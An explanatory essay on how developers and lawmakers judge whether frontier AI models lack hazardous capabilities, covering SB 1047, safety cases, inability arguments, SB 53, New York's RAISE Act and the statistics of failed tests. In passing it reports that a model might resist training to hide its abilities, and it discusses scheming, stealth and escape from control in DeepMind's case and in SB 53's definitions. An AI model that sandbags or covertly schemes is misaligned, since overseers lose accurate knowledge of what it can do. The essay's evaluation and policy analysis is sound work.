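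The civil penalties for a breach were modest compared with the harms. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was at most 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, which would be $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. For later violations, the maximum was 30 percent. Damages were additional and could have been far larger.

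The enrolled text limited the main civil penalties to cases where a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings wrote that this limit applied to any suit by the Attorney General, but the text also allowed injunctions and did not restrict them in the same way. The state could therefore have challenged a company's inadequate tests before anyone was hurt, although Mowshowitz expected this to be difficult.

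### Doubts among supporters

Some of the bill's defenders also found its wording unclear. Under the June 5 draft, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection consulted a dictionary, concluded that this arguably required developers only to try their best not to release the model, and replaced the phrase with a plain prohibition. Brookings accepted that critics had some excuse for misreading the shutdown duty, because the June 20 amendments added the limit that the developer must control the model to "copies and derivatives" but not to "a covered model". Wiener corrected this in August.

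Some supporters of the bill did not welcome the end of the limited duty exemption. Many of the first models above the computing threshold were likely to be harmless, and the exemption freed a developer from most of the bill's requirements once it had good evidence of that. Weaker models could qualify by comparison, so only the few companies at the frontier would have had to make a case from scratch. After the change, even a developer whose thorough tests found no hazardous capabilities still had to pay for audits and file annual statements. Mowshowitz wrote that a developer who finds no dangerous capabilities can verify this "and you can be on your way", which describes the removed exemption better than the final bill.

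The exemption also had a weakness, because a series of exemptions could have rested on one company's tests. If a court had later rejected the first, the status of the others would have been uncertain. Under the final text, each developer had to assess its own model, but could still argue that the model was too weak to cause a critical harm and therefore needed only light safeguards.

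## The view that a structured argument can show a model is too weak

A developer who wants a court or regulator to accept a null result has to explain why the test was the right one and why the result will still hold after release. Some AI safety researchers think developers should set out this reasoning in a safety case, a kind of document already common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

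"Safe enough" refers to outcomes, so a developer cannot satisfy the definition just by showing that it ran the recommended tests. In an example sketched by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is at least one in ten million per year. The example allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software that people build around a model) and for some further training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to prepare a new case. Specifying the setting, the period and the kinds of modification makes it much easier to show that a model lacks hazardous capabilities, because the developer doesn't have to cover everything anyone might ever do.

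The developer still has the burden of proof, since reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. Several industries adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to look for hazards themselves. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some critics think they create false confidence.

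### The inability argument

In March 2024, SB 1047 still required a "positive safety determination". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) called such requirements nebulous because nobody had spelled out the assumptions behind the tests. It compared a dangerous model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is in jail, is not the kind of person who steals, or is an infant who can't walk. An inability argument is the claim that the model, like the infant, is too weak to cause the harm even if someone removes every restriction on it. SB 1047's February definition of a hazardous capability disregarded safeguards, so a developer would have needed this kind of argument.

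The developer first asks a red team, a group of testers who think like attackers, to list the ways someone could use the unrestricted model to cause the harm. For example, a terrorist might ask it for complete instructions for a biological weapon. This step assumes that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers, though Clymer and colleagues accept that the team will miss some strategies. The developer therefore has to identify the likely attackers, estimate their resources and motivation, and argue that the testers are about as good at devising strategies as those attackers.

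It would be too dangerous to test a model by having it help build a real weapon, so the red team designs proxy tasks. These are safe tasks that a model would have to manage before it could carry out one of the strategies. Clymer and colleagues give the example of answering more than half of a set of questions about developing biological weapons. Another of their examples, for a model that might support itself on the internet, is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

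This step assumes that any model with the dangerous capability would pass the proxy task. If that is true, a model that fails the task lacks the capability. Passing does not show that a model has the capability, because a model could answer every exam question and still be of little use in a laboratory.

The developer then trains the model to perform the proxy tasks as well as it can. Members of the red team do the tasks themselves and fine-tune the model on recordings of how they did them. Clymer and colleagues considered this the best method available in 2024. They put less weight on a failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, because the model may never produce a successful attempt to reward.

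The assumption here is that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has. Fine-tuning may fail to do this if there are too few demonstrations, if the training goes wrong, or if the model could do the task only by a method the demonstrators didn't use. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training to hide what it can do. Clymer and colleagues wrote that researchers did not yet understand these assumptions well.

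If the model still fails, the developer has a null result, which can mislead even when the testing was careful. The developer must then argue that the model will keep failing throughout its deployment, which assumes that nobody will find a much better way to use it. A company that keeps the model's weights secure can withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous method, but a company that publishes the weights has to rely on forecasts and a margin of safety.

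Testers can measure that margin by giving the model easier versions of the tasks, since a model that fails even an easy version is further from being dangerous than one that narrowly fails the full task. Clymer and colleagues want the margin to be large. They think that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that even with a model this weak, it is difficult to rule out that later modifications might make it dangerous.

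Opponents of SB 1047 objected that a model has too many uses to test. An inability argument avoids much of that problem, because a model's failure at one well-chosen proxy task can rule out every strategy that requires the same ability. The red team still has to list every strategy that matters, which is a smaller version of the same problem.

### A template for cyberattacks

In November 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute worked out the argument in detail for hacking. Their paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Its main example is roughly as follows.

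| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Cyber risk | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Type of attack | It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks |
| Risk model | It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure |
| Proxy tasks | It stays below the apprentice's level on one set of tasks about finding flaws and another about exploiting them |
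| Test setting | It stays below that level in each way of running the tasks, such as working alone or with a human overseer |

A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test at least the "easiest" risk models. They reason that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. They are easy to score because the solver either finds the string or doesn't.

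The test results support only the claims at the bottom of the table, so the developer also needs evidence that each level supports the one above. To set the pass mark, it could have non-experts and apprentices attempt the tasks with only an internet search. Suppose the non-experts solve 10 percent of the tasks and the apprentices 40 percent. If non-experts using the model solve 20 percent, the model has helped them, but not enough to refute the claim. The developer would also need experts to confirm that the exercises predict success against real infrastructure, and independent reviewers to read the test transcripts and check how hard the testers tried.

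SB 1047 did not define how much help was significant. The template defines it as the gap between a non-expert and an apprentice. A regulator might prefer a different gap, but the developer would at least know what to measure.

The reasoning from easy attacks to hard ones is weaker. A coding model might be useless to a novice, who can't follow its suggestions, but still save an expert weeks on one difficult step. A developer worried about expert attackers would have to test separately whether the model helps them.

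Goemans and colleagues treat novel attacks differently, because nobody can design a proxy task for an attack that nobody has thought of. Instead, the developer must show that it is monitoring for new kinds of attack and can revise the safety case or take the model offline. This policy is sensible, but it doesn't show that the model is too weak to invent a new attack. It also offers little protection once people have downloaded the model's weights.

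Goemans and colleagues list other ways the argument could fail. Developers have an incentive to choose tasks their model does badly on. Governments keep some attack methods secret, and a hostile state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers never saw. The template also includes a few assumptions without support, including that it covers every important reason a test might understate a model's ability.

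The template treats each claim as either true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. This would matter because small doubts about each assumption add up. If an argument depends on five independent assumptions and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, each assumption would have to be about 99 percent likely. If one assumption were false, the model might still be harmless, but the developer would no longer have shown that it is. Goemans and colleagues did not try to connect test results to a numerical limit on risk because they thought nobody could yet do so reliably.

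### What reviewers found in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scheming model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The company argued that such a model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic awareness of its own situation and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. It then presented tests to show that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

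Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining this case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on the company's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in deployment. They also pointed out that developers are trying to build some of the abilities that the model must lack for the case to hold.

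The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither incident required concealment. If a model could cause harm in the same way, a stealth test would not be a necessary proxy task, and a model's failure on it would not rule out the harm.

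Barrett and colleagues concluded that tests of a model's outward behavior alone cannot provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. Their criticism therefore applies more to relying on such a case than to publishing one.

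Some specialists in the safety of conventional machines think AI researchers start the argument too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. AI safety cases usually begin with a finished model and rely on the developer's failure to find problems in it. Feakins and colleagues would also use evidence from earlier stages, such as changes to training that limit what a model can do with chemical or biological weapons. Such evidence would strengthen an inability argument, because reviewers would have a reason to expect the null result before anyone ran the test. It would help less with hacking, which relies on programming skills that developers want their models to have.

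*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 112 studies. Lee and colleagues found that the studies often omitted what would count as acceptable risk or how good the evidence had to be, and that at most a tenth connected safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release. They propose reusable templates that require the developer to state any thresholds and comparisons it relies on, the quality of its evidence, and the events that should trigger a new assessment.

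Lee and colleagues group a model's trained refusals with its lack of knowledge, as limits intrinsic to the model. This grouping could cause problems for a law about hazardous capabilities, because a developer who relied on refusals to argue inability would be presenting a safeguard as a missing capability.

### Comparison with a model already accepted

A developer can avoid most of this work if its model is no stronger than one that others have already accepted as safe. Early drafts of SB 1047 exempted models on this basis if their benchmark scores were low enough, so the developer of a weaker model would not have needed a red team to imagine attacks.

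The comparison assumes that dangerous ability rises and falls with benchmark scores. But a new model trained heavily on virology papers could score lower than its predecessor in mathematics, coding and general knowledge and still be more useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen. The benchmarks therefore have to cover the dangerous subject well enough to detect such a difference.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, contains a more cautious version of the same idea. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. Signatories must set criteria for accepting a risk, usually by defining tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin for later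 improvements in capability, for tests that understate what the model can do, and for safeguards that may fail.

Signatories can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and in particular don't need independent outside evaluators. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that would increase the risk. These extra conditions should exclude the virology model, if the company is honest about its training data. The developer also needs to know the reference model well, which makes it hard to use a rival's closed model as the reference.

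Regulators can enforce the AI Act but not the Code, which is not law. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Its original timetable gave the European Commission the power to enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A company that doesn't follow the Code has to show by other means that it has assessed and reduced the risks, so the comparison with a reference model is one accepted way to argue, but it doesn't give anyone a right to an exemption.

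Developers also compare models in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 stated that the model "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with the company's larger models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. The company had already assessed Fable 5 as having very low alignment risk, the risk that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

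A comparison with an older model can be no more reliable than the judgment about that model. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. A developer who had relied on the earlier assessment to judge a newer model would have had to reconsider that model too. In their review, Lee and colleagues found many claims that a system was no worse than a baseline, with no account of whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe.

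### When models pass the proxy tasks

Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved. They reasoned that a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. A developer can't support the argument by comparing a frontier model with a stronger one that has an accepted safety case, because there is no such model. Showing that a new model is no stronger than an older one doesn't show that it is weak if the older model could already do the proxy tasks.

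In biology, frontier models have reached this point. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The company wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had treated earlier models as if they did, as a precaution. It did the same with the new model.

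An honest developer could not have built an inability argument for the lower threshold on Mythos 5.1's test results. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a set of virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did badly on a task about evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work in practice.

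Anthropic did conclude that the model stays below its higher threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. But the model had exceeded at least one benchmark of notable capability on each of the two automated tests. On one of them, designing RNA sequences, the company judged that the model matched the top performers in the US labor market. Anthropic calls both tests necessary but insufficient indicators, so passing them doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but the company can no longer point to a necessary task that the model fails.

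Its case relies instead on weaknesses that biologists and other testers noticed while working with the model. They found that it rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, and made errors that took expertise to catch. No expert rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. Less reassuringly, in an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered pathogen, graders could not reliably tell the work of teams with plant specialists from that of teams without them, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

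Anthropic held its judgment "with some uncertainty", partly because most testers had used an earlier version of the model without refusal training, which may have had worse weaknesses. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence independently, also noted that the conclusion depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. Such expert judgment is evidence, and may be the best available, but outsiders can't repeat it as easily as an automated test, and the result depends on how well the people involved used the model.

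The same change has happened with AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress in the field. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of the company's automated research tasks, so Anthropic did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing them, and on internal measures that showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. It still judged the model to be below the threshold, but with less confidence than in earlier reports, because the task-based tests were no longer informative and there were early signs of possible acceleration.

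OpenAI has faced the same difficulty. In June 2025 it announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology in its safety framework. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had already handled uncertainty about a lower cyber threshold with GPT-5.3-Codex. This time it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

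The doubt ended in September, when OpenAI (2026) released the model as GPT-6 Astra and described it as the company's first to reach the Critical level. Extra duties would already have applied in August under a law that required the developer to rule out the capability, but not under one that required proof of it.

Developers who can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause harm have to argue that something will stop it from doing so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* for a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They found many doubts that would have defeated a case based on inability alone, so their argument also relied on other safeguards. Inability arguments and comparisons remain useful for the many models well behind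 the frontier, but the most powerful models, which were the main concern of SB 1047's drafters, increasingly need a different kind of argument.

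## The view that law should require disclosure instead

Lawmakers can require developers to publish a safety framework instead of making a model's legality depend on what it can do. The framework states a company's capability thresholds and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Developers would also have to follow the framework, report serious incidents and be liable for any harm. A company whose tests found no hazardous capability would have to describe truthfully what it had tested and found, but would not have to prove that the capability was absent.

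California took this approach in SB 53, and New York followed with its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws focus much more on disclosure than on liability for harm, although liability was central to an early version of the idea.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2024) set out that version in a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. At the time, SB 1047 still required reasonable assurance and would have let the state sue for large penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted to replace most of this "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not decide what was in it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe,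 the developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own framework, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A new state agency with no experience building such models could easily have required the wrong tests. Deterrence would leave the choice of precautions to the people who knew most about the models and give them a financial reason to choose well.

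Deterrence would also make the courts' task easier, because after an attack a court could examine what the model did for the attacker, instead of having to decide before release whether the model might have a capability that no test had revealed. The developer would still have to estimate the danger in advance, but would not have to prove its estimate to an official.

Opponents of SB 1047 objected that the maker of a general-purpose tool is not responsible for its misuse. Anthropic agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on a laptop, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But Anthropic argued that AI developers can train a model to avoid destructive behavior, and so have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. This argument is good for a company that keeps its weights private,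 but weaker for open-weight models, because users may undo the training.

Liability has limits as a deterrent. An attack that killed thousands of people could result in damages greater than the developer's worth, and the developer has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. Victims might also struggle to show which model the attacker had used, or whether the model had helped.

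Wiener adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions, and on August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. In this second letter, Anthropic conceded that under transparency rules alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It therefore also wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability, insurance rules, or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes. It added that detailed rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years. Its case against such rules thus depended partly on timing, and the two-year mark passed in August 2026.

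### The veto and the working group

When Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047, he still supported legal requirements that went beyond disclosure. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

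Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that this was hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill would mainly have made developers adopt and follow such protocols. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

The argument for disclosure came from the working group that Newsom convened. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It argued that developers know the most about their models, so the state should make them share that knowledge and let independent experts check it. Developers shared little at the time. In a 2024 index, major developers scored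 an average of 31 percent for transparency about reducing risks.

Bommasani and colleagues used the tobacco industry as a warning. Cigarette companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but spent decades telling the public that the science was uncertain. Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Earlier disclosure might have saved many lives. Bommasani and colleagues also thought disclosure would help careful companies, which could use their published and verified practices to defend themselves in court.

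The comparison suits a developer that has found a dangerous capability and would prefer to keep quiet about it. It helps less with a null result, because the developer may not know whether the capability is there and cannot disclose what it doesn't know. Publication does let outsiders see how hard the testers tried. But Bommasani and colleagues noted that people may treat pre-release tests as assurances of safety, so a published null result could create more confidence than it deserves.

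### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

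- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

This list is more precise than SB 1047's, partly because it has no clause on other harms "of comparable severity". It is also narrower. For example, a coding model that saves a human expert weeks in an attack on a water utility would probably not meet the cyberattack clause, because a person would be directing the attack.

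An earlier draft would have covered that case. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for a hearing on July 16, the draft separately defined "dangerous capability" to include the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of mass harm involving such a capability. The committee proposed also requiring developers to publish their own capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them.

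By September, amendments had merged the definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk, one of several changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to opponents' concerns. The amendments removed the words about assisting a cyberattack but kept the duty to describe capability thresholds. The final law therefore does not define dangerous capabilities separately, but developers are still expected to have their own definitions.

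That expectation is part of the framework duty, which applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", reduces those risks, and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. SB 53 does not prohibit releasing any model on the basis of its capabilities, so a company can lawfully release one after an inconclusive test if it follows its framework and doesn't mislead anyone.

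Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incident reports could provide evidence from real use, which tests before release cannot. But most of the definition of a critical safety incident covers only incidents that have already hurt someone. If a user got detailed help with a weapon but never built it, the developer would not ordinarily have to report it.

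The ban on false statements comes closest to regulating what a company concludes from a null result. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and "was reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere claim based on careless tests gets no protection. If a company announced that its model could not help anyone make a pathogen, and the claim proved false, a court would have to decide whether the evidence had justified it. That is much like the question under SB 1047, but it arises only if the company chooses to make the claim. A company that reported only its tests and their limits would face much less legal risk.

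The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, reduced from $10 million in an earlier draft, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. This maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty provision doesn't apply to them. CalChamber and two other trade associations still thought $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

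SB 53 creates no new liability for a catastrophe. It preserves existing remedies, so victims can still sue for negligence, but it does not direct courts to consider the quality of a developer's framework, a step Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047. The legislature also removed much of the verification that the working group wanted. It dropped the July amendments' requirement for annual independent audits from 2030 and the July draft's requirement that developers explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments.

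Anthropic supported the bill anyway. In a letter that the committee quoted, it contrasted disclosure with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also argued that without a legal duty, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs and publish less.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to making the legality of a release depend on a finding about the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill did not define an unreasonable risk. A developer would have had to judge whether its null results were good enough, and the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release.

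Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In her memorandum, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that they replaced much of the text with language from California's law but kept some of New York's own provisions.

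| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property or financial damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Ban on release because of risk | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
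| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) prohibits a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The text no longer mentions injunctions and does not ban unreasonably risky releases, so a company would not break the law simply by releasing a model with a hazardous capability.

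New York is stricter than California in two ways that matter for thresholds. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, while California requires them only to describe their approach. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and may require developers to publish more. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

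### When developers write the definition

Under both laws, a company still has to determine whether its model has a hazardous capability to know which of its own safeguards it must apply, but the company also decides what counts as a hazardous capability. The California committee acknowledged that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards". A framework with no thresholds would probably violate the law, but one with very high thresholds might not.

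The developer also chooses the burden and standard of proof. Suppose two companies test similar models and each estimates a 30 percent chance that its model could help a novice make a pathogen. One company's framework requires extra safeguards only if the model more likely than not has this capability. The other's requires them unless the company is 95 percent confident that the capability is absent. Only the second company has to add safeguards, but both have complied with the law.

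The penalties may encourage weak or vague promises. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a strict and exact threshold gives the Attorney General more to enforce than a loose one. A developer can also change a threshold that has become inconvenient, and has 30 days to publish any material change with a justification. As written, the California law would let a developer raise a threshold, release a model under the new one and explain the change weeks later, although it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment at release.

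Still, a company can write a much more precise threshold than a legislature. SB 1047 never specified how much harder an attack had to be without a model to count as "significantly more difficult". A developer can name the tests it will use, the score that meets the threshold, the kind of attacker it assumes and what it will do if the results are unclear. It can revise these when a test becomes too easy or researchers find a better way to bring out a model's abilities, and both states require a review at least once a year. A legislature would usually have to pass another bill to change its threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, but only on which models and companies the law should cover.

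This argument strongly supports letting developers work out the technical details, but not letting them decide how much risk the public should accept. Knowing how to choose a good virology test does not qualify a company to decide whether a 30 percent chance of a dangerous capability is low enough. Lawmakers could set the burden and standard of proof and leave the choice of tests to the companies.

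Outside bodies could also supply common standards. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025) argued in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that outside bodies could carry out tests that a state could not, including some that require sensitive national security information. Under SB 53, the state may accept an equivalent federal standard only for incident reports. For capability thresholds, a company must explain how it incorporates outside standards into its framework, but it does not have to adopt any particular one.

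Publication at least lets outsiders compare companies' thresholds. If a model contributed to a catastrophe, victims suing its developer for negligence could cite a rival's stricter threshold as evidence of what a prudent company would have done. The developer would then have to defend its own threshold in court.

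## How much a failed test shows

A court, regulator or developer weighing a null result has to judge how likely the model is to have the capability even though the testers did not find it.

### Counting failures

If a model fails a dangerous task in all 300 test attempts, its true success rate could still be above zero. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 74 percent chance of failing 300 times in a row.

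If the success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 300 attempts fail, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 1 percent, meaning that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of failing every time.

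A success rate of 1 percent would produce about 10,000 successes in a million attempts. The testers would need three million attempts without a success to lower the limit to one in a million. Past failures are also weak evidence that future attempts will fail. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely should, after 300 failures, see only about an even chance that the next 300 attempts will all fail too.

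Engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies together would still take 114 years. They also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, engineers would have had to fix 23 bugs before the trend reached the required rate, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

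Littlewood agreed in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calling the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that an international safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing but recognizes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

AI testers have one advantage over the engineers, which is speed. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than it runs in real life. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once on short questions, so a few million attempts may be practical. But somebody also has to check each answer, which Butler and Finelli noted can take longer than producing it. A multiple-choice answer takes almost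 no time to check, while properly checking a laboratory protocol could take weeks of lab work.

Long tasks are expensive to run even when they are easy to score. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in November 2026, the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and three million about $500 million. Testers therefore often make only ten or twelve attempts at such a task, and ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent.

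The rule of three also assumes that the test attempts resemble the real ones. Attackers look for prompts that work, then keep and share them, so the success rate that matters is the rate with the best method anyone finds. They can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, 100 independent attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Retrying helps a hacker, who can see whether the break-in worked, more than it helps someone following a protocol for a pathogen, who might need weeks of laboratory work to discover that the instructions were wrong.

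### From a null result to a probability

More attempts of the same kind reduce the uncertainty about how often a model succeeds under the test conditions. But a law about hazardous capabilities also concerns methods the testers never tried. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, can account for both kinds of uncertainty.

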